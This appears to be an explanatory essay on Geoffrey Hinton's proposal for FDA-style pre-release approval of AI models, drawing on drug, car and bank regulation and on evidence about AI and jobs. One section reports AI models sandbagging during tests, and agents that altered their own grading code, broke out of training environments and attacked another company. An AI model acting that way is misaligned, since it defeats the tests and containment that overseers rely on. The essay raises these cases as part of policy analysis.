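In October 2026 Hinton backed pre-release approval, a rule that a company may not sell or deploy a product until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The idea had come up at a private bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September (announced in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan, 2026). Hinton said afterwards that the comparison with medicines had resonated with lawmakers (*'Godfather of AI' explains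 how humanity could end*, Ma, 2026).

Hinton discussed approval before release on 6 October on *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, Nayeema Raza's podcast. He said a drug maker must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug, and that AI should face at least the same demand. His remarks appear in Chinese translation in IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The same report mentions that OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because tests had raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself and could have chosen to release the model.

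The idea of requiring approval before release was at least three years old when Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, called Hinton's proposal new and bold. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had just testified to the Senate, asked for an approval process for any AI deployed on a large scale. In *Two Models of AI Oversight*, Marcus wanted developers to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, and wanted independent outsiders to audit the system after release. Hinton's version, as reported, covers only safety, and that difference matters a good deal when economists estimate the cost.

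Under SB 53, a company can release a model without waiting for officials to act, but an approval system would keep the model in the laboratory until they approved it. An understaffed regulator would therefore be a serious obstacle to business under an approval system but harmless to it under SB 53.

### How the FDA approves a medicine

In 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, Congress first required drug companies to show that their products were safe. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object within a set time. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to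 prove that it was effective as well as safe.

A new drug passes through several stages, and more people take it at each one. Hinton has not said what the equivalents for AI would be, so the right-hand column below is only one plausible version.

| Stage | What happens with a medicine | A possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | The company tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, and the FDA has 30 days to object to a trial | The developer gives notice of a large training run and shows that its test computers are properly sealed off |
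| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 100 people take it, to find a safe dose | A few staff test the model for dangerous abilities in isolation |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it works | Vetted outsiders use it for limited tasks |
| Phase 3 | Some 300 to 3,000 patients take part in a controlled comparison | A larger trial compares users with and without the model, while independent teams attack its safeguards |
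| Review | FDA staff examine the data, usually with a target of 6 or 10 months | A regulator examines the safety case and repeats the main tests |
| After approval | The company reports side effects, and the FDA can demand warnings or withdraw approval | The developer reports incidents, and the regulator can order it to restrict or shut off access |

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Hinton's billion dollars is a fair estimate of the cost of bringing one there. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) puts the median at $985 million. But that figure includes the cost of inventing the drug, paying for failures and tying up investors' money for years. A company would bear much of that cost even without a regulator, so the figure overstates the cost of approval.

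For AI, the most useful part of the system may be the gradual increase in exposure. A new version of a popular chatbot can reach millions of people on its first day. A regulator could instead allow 10,000 users, then a million, and require evidence at each stage. Developers sometimes choose to release in stages, but a competitor's launch gives them a reason to skip one.

### Where an AI model differs from a drug

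Researchers running a drug trial fix a measure of success in advance, called an endpoint, such as the number of strokes in five years, but a general-purpose model has no single job and so no obvious endpoint. One participant in a 2023 discussion published by the Rotman School of Management called the comparison with drug approval mistaken for a related reason. The participant argued that regulating AI is like regulating quantum mechanics, and that governments should regulate particular applications, as they do with planes and nuclear power.

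That works for a chatbot that gives medical advice. It works less well where the danger comes from general ability, since a model that is very good at repairing software is probably also good at breaking into it, whatever its developer sells it for. A regulator could work without the missing endpoint by listing abilities and behaviours that would rule out release, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, rather than judging whether the model is good. That would be closer to the 1938 law than to the 1962 one.

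Trials are poor at detecting rare, serious harms. If a harm occurs with probability *p* for each patient, the chance of seeing none among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So a trial of 3,000 people with no deaths shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the drug kills fewer than about one in 1,000. Regulators can accept this because a drug's victims fall ill one at a time and doctors can stop prescribing it. But all copies of an AI model share the same flaws, and one failure could affect people who never used it.

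Unlike a medicine, an AI model may be able to behave differently because it is being tested. Hinton told the comedian Jon Stewart in October 2025 that AI models already pretend to be less intelligent than they are when people test them, according to The Singju Post. On the PBS programme *Firing Line* in November 2026, he described AI agents that tried to break into another company's systems and change the code that graded them. If models can do this, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that they are safe. A regulator would also need to see how the developer trained the model and, as far as the science allows, what is going on inside it.

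Medicines also stay the same after approval, and a maker who changes the formula has to go back to the FDA. AI developers often retrain their models, and business customers connect them to new tools. Hinton told Stewart that the training that makes a model behave well is "fairly superficial" and that someone else can easily undo it. The FDA already partly addresses changes by the developer, because makers of medical devices that contain AI can get a plan of future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could not cover the changes other people make to a model with open weights.

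The most serious difference is that an AI model can do harm before it is released, while a dangerous drug does none in a locked cabinet. Huxiu reports that Hinton said on Raza's podcast that a model sitting in a file does nothing either, but that the risk begins once the company runs it to test it. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ma describes such agents as breaking out of supposedly secure training environments. A regulator that waited for an application to release the product would have been too late to prevent the attack.

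The drug system also guards against the dangers of testing, which Hinton's phrase about releasing products leaves out. The FDA can stop a trial before the first volunteer takes a pill. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to satisfy a regulator that their containment was adequate before they switched on a very capable model. Approval at that stage would protect people from the tests as well as the product, but it would involve regulators much more in a company's daily research.

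Hinton's own timetable is another difficulty. He guessed on the podcast that only a year or two might remain before things got much worse, and human trials of a new drug usually take longer than that. Congress would have to pass a law and create or expand an agency, which would then have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. A smaller start would be to let independent evaluators, whom Hinton has asked for, hold back a release for a few weeks. According to Huxiu, he accepts that AI could help them with the testing but thinks people should still decide which risks society takes.

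### Peltzman on the 1962 law

The 1962 law let economists compare drug development before and after a stricter rule. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman counted the drugs that contained a new active molecule. Companies introduced about 41 a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the law accounted for essentially the whole drop.

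Peltzman then looked for savings from the requirement to prove that drugs worked, which should have been large if doctors had been wasting patients' money on useless drugs before 1962. He found little sign of them. He thought market penalties for selling useless drugs were already strong enough to leave a regulator little to improve. He estimated that the law's net harm to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the roughly $5 billion they spent on drugs each year, or $250 million to $500 million.

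The number of new drugs had started to fall before Congress acted, which weakened his explanation for the drop. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which tightened its rules later and less severely. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, so something besides American law was evidently making new drugs harder to find. The remaining twofold difference was still large, and Grabowski and his colleagues attributed most of it to regulation.

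Peltzman's view of the benefits has held up worse. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the agency had ruled on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about 31 per cent, not effective. Some of those may have sold very little, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market had already driven out most useless drugs.

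Later evidence suggests that some of the delay was avoidable. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe cut no more than about 56,000. However, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that companies more often had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons if the FDA had approved it just before its deadline.

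Much of Peltzman's criticism concerns the requirement to prove that a drug works, and Hinton isn't asking AI developers to prove that their models are useful. The criticism applies more to Marcus's version, in which benefits must outweigh risks, because it would have been hard in 2022 to list the benefits of ChatGPT for a regulator. A safety test would still hold back some good products, but it would let customers find out what a model is good for.

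### Tabarrok and the cost nobody sees

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, has spent years arguing that the FDA is too cautious. He and Daniel Klein explain why on their website *Is the FDA Safe and Effective?*. They argue that an official who approves a bad drug will face grieving families and probably a congressional hearing, but nobody will confront the official for delaying a good one, because the patients who die in the meantime don't know that the drug would have saved them. Tabarrok calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". It is therefore sensible for the official to ask for one more study, even when waiting for it will cause more deaths than the study prevents.

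Klein and Tabarrok cite an estimate by the pharmacologist William Wardell that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also shows why officials hesitate to approve drugs, because it damaged some patients' eyes in a way the early trials had missed. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same family offered similar benefits without that injury, so people did die because of the years spent waiting for them.

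Tabarrok went further in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* (2000). Once the FDA has approved a drug for one illness, an American doctor may prescribe it for another without official proof that it works for that one. Tabarrok argued that doctors handle this freedom well, so proof that a drug works could be voluntary for its first use too. But Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford found in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that about a fifth of the prescriptions they studied were for unapproved uses, and that 73 per cent of those had little or no scientific support.

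The argument about unseen harm applies directly to Hinton, although neither Peltzman nor Tabarrok was answering him in these works. Hinton expects AI to do wonderful things in health care. If he is right, people would die because of a year's delay to a model that helps doctors diagnose cancer, and nobody could identify them. The Rotman participant made the same complaint about drug approval, saying that the existing system is "costing lives".

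One reply is that the lives a cautious regulator saves are just as invisible, since nobody can identify the American children whom Kelsey saved from thalidomide. Another is that Tabarrok's most persuasive cases are about dying patients who want to take a risk with their own bodies. An AI-designed virus would endanger people who never consented to the risk and may never have used the model or heard of the company.

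His argument is a reason against applying one standard to everything. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strong the evidence for a drug should be, given the severity of the disease. They found that the usual threshold, which accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does nothing, is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where most patients die soon without a better treatment. A regulator of AI would have the same reason to approve most models quickly and reserve long reviews for a few.

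### When six months of delay is worth it

Suppose a regulator holds back a new model for six months to review it, and each month of delay costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, or $12 billion in total. Suppose also that the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that the review cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The review then reduces the expected harm by $15 billion, which is $3 billion more than the delay costs.

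If the review only halves the risk, to 1 per cent, it saves $10 billion, which is less than the delay costs. To break even, it has to cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points, or 60 per cent. Nobody knows whether current tests can do that, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make it much harder.

The sum changes quickly with the assumptions:

- A three-month review costs $6 billion, so it needs to remove only 30 per cent of the danger.
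- If the worst harm is $100 billion, the original cut of 1.5 points saves $1.5 billion, which doesn't cover even one month's delay.
- If half of the danger simply moves to a foreign developer outside the rules, the cut in the world's risk falls to 0.75 points and the six-month delay no longer pays.

These figures support the case for a fast, well-staffed regulator that concentrates on the few models capable of enormous harm. They also show why a company would not delay a release voluntarily. The $100 billion developer in the earlier liability example would gain at most $1.5 billion from the reduced risk. If it would have earned even a quarter of the $12 billion in lost benefits, or $3 billion, it does better by releasing at once.

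A real calculation would be harder. The $2 billion has to include what users gain beyond the price they pay, which does not appear in any company's accounts, and should exclude sales that are only delayed. An official's figure for the 2 per cent will be a guess, and the people arguing over the release will each prefer their own.

### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study a version of this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, many sectors of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the new technology is safe.

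The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in step with the technology. This is surprising because waiting means giving up more when a technology improves faster. Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt too early.

This supports Hinton's general instinct fairly well, though it does not quite support an agency like the FDA. In the model, a single tax or rule for the whole economy helps but is usually not enough, because the possible damage differs between sectors. A regulator following this reasoning might let film studios use a new AI system long before it let electricity companies do so. That approach suits misuse and accidents in particular industries, but it helps less with a system that escapes from its developer's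 own computers, because those computers are not in any customer's sector.

The result also depends on how people learn about the danger. In the basic model, they learn as time passes, regardless of how many firms use the technology. Gans, the economist who answered Hinton in 2023, challenged this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He shows that if regulators learn mainly by watching real use, slow adoption also slows learning, so faster adoption can be better. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can undo it.

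Gans seems right about many ordinary harms. No laboratory test would have revealed everything students do with chatbots, and a school can change its policy next term. But his argument, like the experiments he proposed in 2023, doesn't extend to harms that society might not survive. The case for approval therefore depends mainly on how reversible the harm is and whether tests can reveal it in advance, and less on how capable the model is.

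### Cars and the drivers who relax

Hinton's car with a steering wheel is a figure of speech, but the United States regulates real cars differently from how he proposes to regulate AI. Under a 1966 law, federal officials write safety standards for things like seat belts and brakes, but they don't approve each new model before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some of them and can order a recall. European countries do require official approval for each type of car before it goes on sale.

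In the agency's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane (2015) estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half. The rules added only about $840 to the price of an average car in 2001, according to another of the agency's studies.

Regulation doesn't account for all of Kahane's total, however. The total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it. Seat belts also save only the people who wear them, and belt use owes a lot to state laws and changing habits. The death rate was already falling well before 1966, from about 9 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1946 to 5.5 in 1966. It reached about 1.1 by 2012.

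Peltzman raised a deeper objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineers had calculated that road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the compulsory equipment, but Peltzman replied that they had treated drivers' behaviour as fixed. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to be careful. Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many deaths there would have been without it. The actual number was about the same. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had also led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

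Most later researchers have found that drivers offset some but not all of the benefit. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, found signs of riskier driving but a clear net saving of lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belts reduced deaths by less than the government had assumed, but they found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly.

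The evidence for Peltzman's idea is stronger for some other equipment. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among the drivers they studied. They suggest that people used the extra safety to travel faster. Drivers may respond more to better brakes than to seat belts because they notice the brakes on every trip, whereas a seat belt makes no difference until a crash.

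Something similar could happen with approved AI. A hospital might stop checking a model's advice once the government had approved it as safe, or a company might give an approved agent access to its bank accounts. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. The history of car safety suggests that it would reduce the benefit of approval without eliminating it, and that a regulator should monitor how people use a product as well as how it performs in tests.

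The American system lets manufacturers certify their own cars, which society can accept because the early failures are small and visible. If a new car has faulty brakes, a few people may die before the manufacturer recalls the rest. The same reasoning holds for most AI products, and self-certification with strong recall powers might be the better choice for them. It doesn't hold for a model whose first serious failure could cost $1 trillion.

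### Canada's banks in 2008

Hinton lives in Toronto, where most of Canada's big banks are based. These banks are often cited as an example of strict regulation that lets private firms survive and prosper, because no Canadian bank failed in the 2008 financial crisis and the government did not have to take a stake in any of them. In the United States, 25 banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009.

Canada's rules were stricter than America's in several ways. A Canadian bank's total assets could normally be no more than 20 times its capital, the money that its owners stand to lose before its creditors do. Large American investment banks had reached about 30 times. At 30 times, a fall of just over 3 per cent in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' capital, while at 20 times it takes a fall of 5 per cent. Canadian banks also had to insure any mortgage for which the buyer put down less than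 a fifth of the price. One federal regulator supervised them all, whereas American banks could fall under several agencies.

It is difficult to give the rules all the credit, because no Canadian bank failed in the Great Depression either, when about 9,000 American ones did. Canada had no central bank until 1935 and no public deposit insurance until 1967. In *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008 (or in 1930, or 1907, or …)?* (2015), Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff trace the difference to the nineteenth century. Canada allowed a few large banks with branches across the country, so a bad harvest in one province could not ruin them, while American laws favoured thousands of small local banks. In the United States, much risky lending later moved to firms that were not banks, and no single regulator could see all of it.

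In *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009), Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang compared the accounts of 72 large banks in rich countries and found that those relying on ordinary customers' deposits did best. Banks that borrowed from financial markets were in trouble as soon as those markets stopped lending. Canadian banks had plenty of deposits, partly because a few of them dominated Canadian banking. Ratnovski and Huang also credit rules that discouraged excessive risk.

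Having a few big banks was not enough by itself. Ireland and the Netherlands also had concentrated banking systems, and their governments had to rescue several large banks. The most convincing explanation is that a small number of banks with secure profits had less reason to gamble, and that one regulator could watch them closely. In 1998 the Canadian government had also stopped four of the biggest banks from merging into two.

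The banks relied on public support more than their reputation suggests. During the crisis, a federal agency bought about $69 billion of insured mortgages from them, which gave them cash when markets were frozen. *The Big Banks' Big Secret* (Macdonald, 2012) estimates that total support from Canadian and American authorities peaked at $114 billion. Most of that was loans against good security and purchases of mortgages the government already guaranteed, so it was far from a bailout of failed firms, but the public still carried part of the risk.

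For AI, the useful part of this history is how regulators supervise banks. They see confidential figures throughout the year and can demand changes before anything fails. Continuous supervision suits a danger that begins inside the company better than a single decision on the day of release. Capital rules also suggest that developers could be required to hold their own funds against the harm they risk, in addition to compulsory insurance.

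The stability of Canada's banks may have depended on weak competition. If frontier AI is also safer with three or four firms that face little competition, good supervision may come with high prices. A government would find a concentrated AI market easier to supervise, but customers would pay more than in a competitive one.

### What profitable regulated firms prove

According to Ma, Hinton says the point of regulation is "not to stop people getting rich by developing things". Companies in these industries have made large profits while regulated, which supports him on this point. *Profitability of Large Pharmaceutical Companies Compared With Other Large Public Companies* (Ledley and colleagues, 2020) found that big drug makers kept a median of 13.8 per cent of their revenue as profit between 2000 and 2018, against 7.7 per cent for the other large companies. Royal Bank of Canada earned about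 C$4.6 billion in 2008, during the financial crisis. CIBC, another Canadian bank, lost C$2.1 billion that year, largely on American mortgage investments, so Canadian rules did not prevent every bad investment.

These profits are weaker evidence for regulated capitalism than they look. A start-up can't easily fund a phase 3 trial or open a national chain of bank branches, so rules that protect the public can also protect established firms from competition. Customers then pay part of the profit through higher prices. Drug companies also earn money from patents, which are monopolies granted by the government. OpenAI or Google could plausibly stay rich under an approval system, but that would not show that the system did any good. Showing that requires evidence about outcomes, such as deaths per mile on the road or the share of medicines that work.

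Those outcomes also let regulators correct their mistakes. Officials could count road deaths every year, and researchers could compare American medicine with British medicine and Canadian banks with American ones. The rules mostly came after disasters such as a poisonous elixir, thousands of road deaths and a run of bank failures had shown what to measure. Governments can learn in the same way about chatbots and most other AI products. But to prevent the loss of control that Hinton fears most, they would have to write the rule before they had anything to count, and they might never find out whether a model they had refused to approve was dangerous.

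## Jobs, taxes and who receives the gains

AI models that pass every safety test could still put thousands of people out of work, and Hinton expects job losses on a large scale. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He said a few people would become much richer and most would become poorer. "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system," he said (Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*).

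At the end of October, Hinton went further on Bloomberg television. Asked whether the technology companies' investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he replied, "I believe that it can't." Ma (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments* that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon expected to invest $420 billion in their next fiscal year.

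Hinton told Sanders in November that AI would create some new jobs, but far fewer than it eliminated. He also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, saying that the next year or two is clear but nobody can see ten years ahead, as Fore (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*. His prediction of mass unemployment has no date, so it is hard to say whether it falls within the period he thinks can be forecast.

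Blaming "the capitalist system" is too vague to suggest a remedy. In June 2026 Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who modelled the slow adoption of dangerous technologies, called the current discussion of capitalism "brainless" because the word covers countries as different as Sweden and Honduras. He made the remark to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, and was not answering Hinton. Hinton put it better when he told Bloomberg that the problem lies in "how we organize society", and when he said, in The Singju Post's transcript, that a big rise in productivity should make everybody better off in a society that shares things fairly.

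### Why a lost job is not like pollution

Hinton proposes making harmful social-media feed designs less profitable. That remedy fits job losses less well, because an employer who replaces workers may be doing something lawful and useful.

Suppose a clerk costs her employer $50,000 a year and an AI system can do her work for $5,000. She loses her job and finds another at $35,000. The employer gains $45,000 a year and she loses $15,000. Society is $30,000 better off, because the old work still gets done and she now produces something else. But nobody has to compensate her unless a rule requires it. A $15,000 charge on the employer would cover her loss, and the employer would still replace her because doing so would still save money.

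Economists don't usually treat a loss of this kind as an externality that needs correcting. A baker loses income when a cheaper bakery opens across the street, but customers gain at least as much as the baker loses. If governments had blocked every change that lowered somebody's income, most people would still be on farms.

If the clerk never finds another job, she loses $50,000, leaving aside the value of her free time, while the employer still gains $45,000. Society is $5,000 worse off because it has paid for AI to do work she could have done. The employer compares the cost of AI with her wage, but society should compare it with the value of whatever she does next. Hinton's forecast of lasting unemployment is therefore more serious than his forecast of inequality, because if displaced workers don't find other jobs, there may be no overall gain to share.

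### From 25 minutes to five

Hinton gives the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the letter it writes and finishes in five. Hinton concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people like her.

That is true only if the number of letters stays the same. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose *e* is constant, and the price of a service and the labour it takes both fall to a fifth of their old levels. Customers then buy 5^*e* times as much, so employment is multiplied by 5^*e*/5, or 5^(*e* − 1).

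| Elasticity *e* | Output compared with before | Jobs for every 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 |

Complaint letters are near the top of the table because cheaper replies lead few people to complain more. Hinton contrasts them with health care, which he calls "much more elastic". If doctors became five times as efficient, he says, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price. That is an elasticity of exactly 1, at which doctors keep their jobs but hospitals have no reason to hire more.

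The best-known evidence suggests a much lower figure. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly gave American families insurance that covered different shares of their medical bills. Its researchers estimated an elasticity of about 0.2, which would leave only 28 of every 100 doctors in work. But they measured how patients responded to bills over a few years, not what would happen if waiting lists vanished or AI made new treatments possible, so Hinton may still be right about the long run.

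The formula also holds only if the firm passes its savings on to customers. A firm with no competitors could keep its price unchanged. It would then sell no more than before, cut its staff to 20 whatever the elasticity, and keep the savings as profit. If it passed on only enough to halve the price, it would employ 57 people at an elasticity of 1.5, compared with 224 if it passed on all the savings. Hinton's prediction of more profit and fewer jobs is therefore most likely to come true where competition is weak.

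Hinton's example of the doctors also counts against his claim to Bloomberg that AI companies have to replace workers to make enough money. A hospital would pay well for AI that let the same staff treat five times as many patients, so an AI company can make money without replacing anyone. A billion people paying $20 a month for subscriptions would also bring in $240 billion a year. Replacing workers may be the largest source of income for AI companies, but Hinton hasn't shown that the other sources are too small.

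### New work, scarce chips and cheaper goods

Market-oriented economists note that people have made predictions like Hinton's before. Mechanisation cut farming's share of American jobs from 40 per cent in 1900 to less than 2 per cent, and the farmers' descendants became nurses, programmers and pilots. *The Robot Won’t Take Your Job. The Government Might*, an essay published by a free-market institute in Mises Wire, does not mention Hinton but uses this history to argue that cheaper production always creates new wants and new work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

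New work helps displaced people only if they can do it better or more cheaply than machines can. Hinton asks what new jobs AI could create if it can do all routine intellectual work. Both sides of this debate cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks and let banks run branches with fewer staff, so banks opened more branches and the number of American tellers kept rising for decades. That number has fallen steeply since about 2010, as customers moved to banking by phone, which took over most of a teller's tasks.

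Mises Wire also argues that customers pay for accountability. A surgeon or lawyer can lose a licence and a livelihood, while an AI system has nothing to lose. That is a good reason to expect that some people will stay in charge, though it doesn't show how many. Hinton's niece is still responsible for every letter she sends, but her employer needs fewer people to do her job.

A second reply is comparative advantage, the principle that producers do best by specialising in the work that requires them to give up the least. Suppose an hour on an AI chip can produce $100 of drug research or 20 letters, while a person can write four letters an hour and do no drug research. The AI is better at both, but while chips are scarce, using one for an hour of letters means giving up $100 of research, or $5 a letter, so an employer would pay a person up to $20 an hour to write them. If chips became so plentiful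 that another hour on one added only $1 of research, an AI letter would cost 5 cents and the person's hour would be worth 20 cents. People would still have useful work, but their wages could be too low to live on.

The third reply is that falling prices can make up for falling wages. If wages fall by 20 per cent while AI makes everything 40 per cent cheaper, a worker can buy a third more than before. This fails for anyone with no wage, and it helps less with things AI can't make cheaper, such as land in a popular city. Mises Wire relies on the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who argued that production creates the income to buy what it produces. But Say's argument doesn't establish who gets that income. If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all the income would go to their owners, who might spend it on land and more machines.

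### The radiologists

Hinton has made one forecast about jobs that is now old enough to check. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years ended last month. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). By then the FDA had cleared hundreds of AI tools for medical images. That year, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of reading images, and had got the timing wrong but not the direction.

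Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time reading images. They spent the rest on other tasks, such as talking to doctors and patients and supervising scans. Even AI that read images perfectly would therefore have left work for 64 of every 100 radiologists if demand had stayed the same, and demand for scans was growing. Hospitals also need a doctor who is legally responsible for each diagnosis.

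Hinton's mistake was to infer what employers will do directly from what AI can do. In December 2025 he again forecast AI's abilities, predicting that during 2026 it would become able to "replace many other jobs", according to Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*. He could be right without any rise in unemployment. Still, radiology is unusually protected, whereas a complaints clerk has no licence, needs little training and spends most of the day on the one task that AI now does.

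### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people until June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15 per cent.

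Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in these firms rose by 6 per cent. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more people. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to improve their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the firms they studied than in national surveys. The review *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also cites evidence that job adverts for junior and senior staff in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out.

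Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They measured how young workers' employment changed in exposed industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same figure for older workers. By this measure, young workers' relative employment had fallen by about 16 per cent by the end of 2025, roughly as much as it fell after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In those recessions exposed industries also shed older workers, but it isn't clear that they have this time. Meng and Chen conclude that beginners seem to have less access to exposed jobs, but that they can't tell from the data whether AI is responsible.

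Unemployment figures give a weaker signal. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because workers in them take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond calculates that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most a third of the overall fall in the rate at which unemployed people find work.

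These results conflict less than they appear to. The Dallas Fed points out that the official survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but never got a first job is not counted as an unemployed programmer. Slower hiring can therefore shrink an occupation without raising its unemployment rate.

The most careful comparison of people who use AI with people who don't comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they found no effect on either after two years and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent, even for people early in their careers. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), adds that employers were reorganising tasks and that some chatbot users were moving to better-paid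 occupations. However, comparing users with non-users can miss a change that affects everyone in an occupation, and the study covered chatbots rather than today's AI agents.

The largest and roughest estimate of lost jobs comes from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, reported in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The study found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 predicts. Its researchers warn that higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring in the pandemic may explain part of the gap. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 2026 update from the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear effect of AI on employment.

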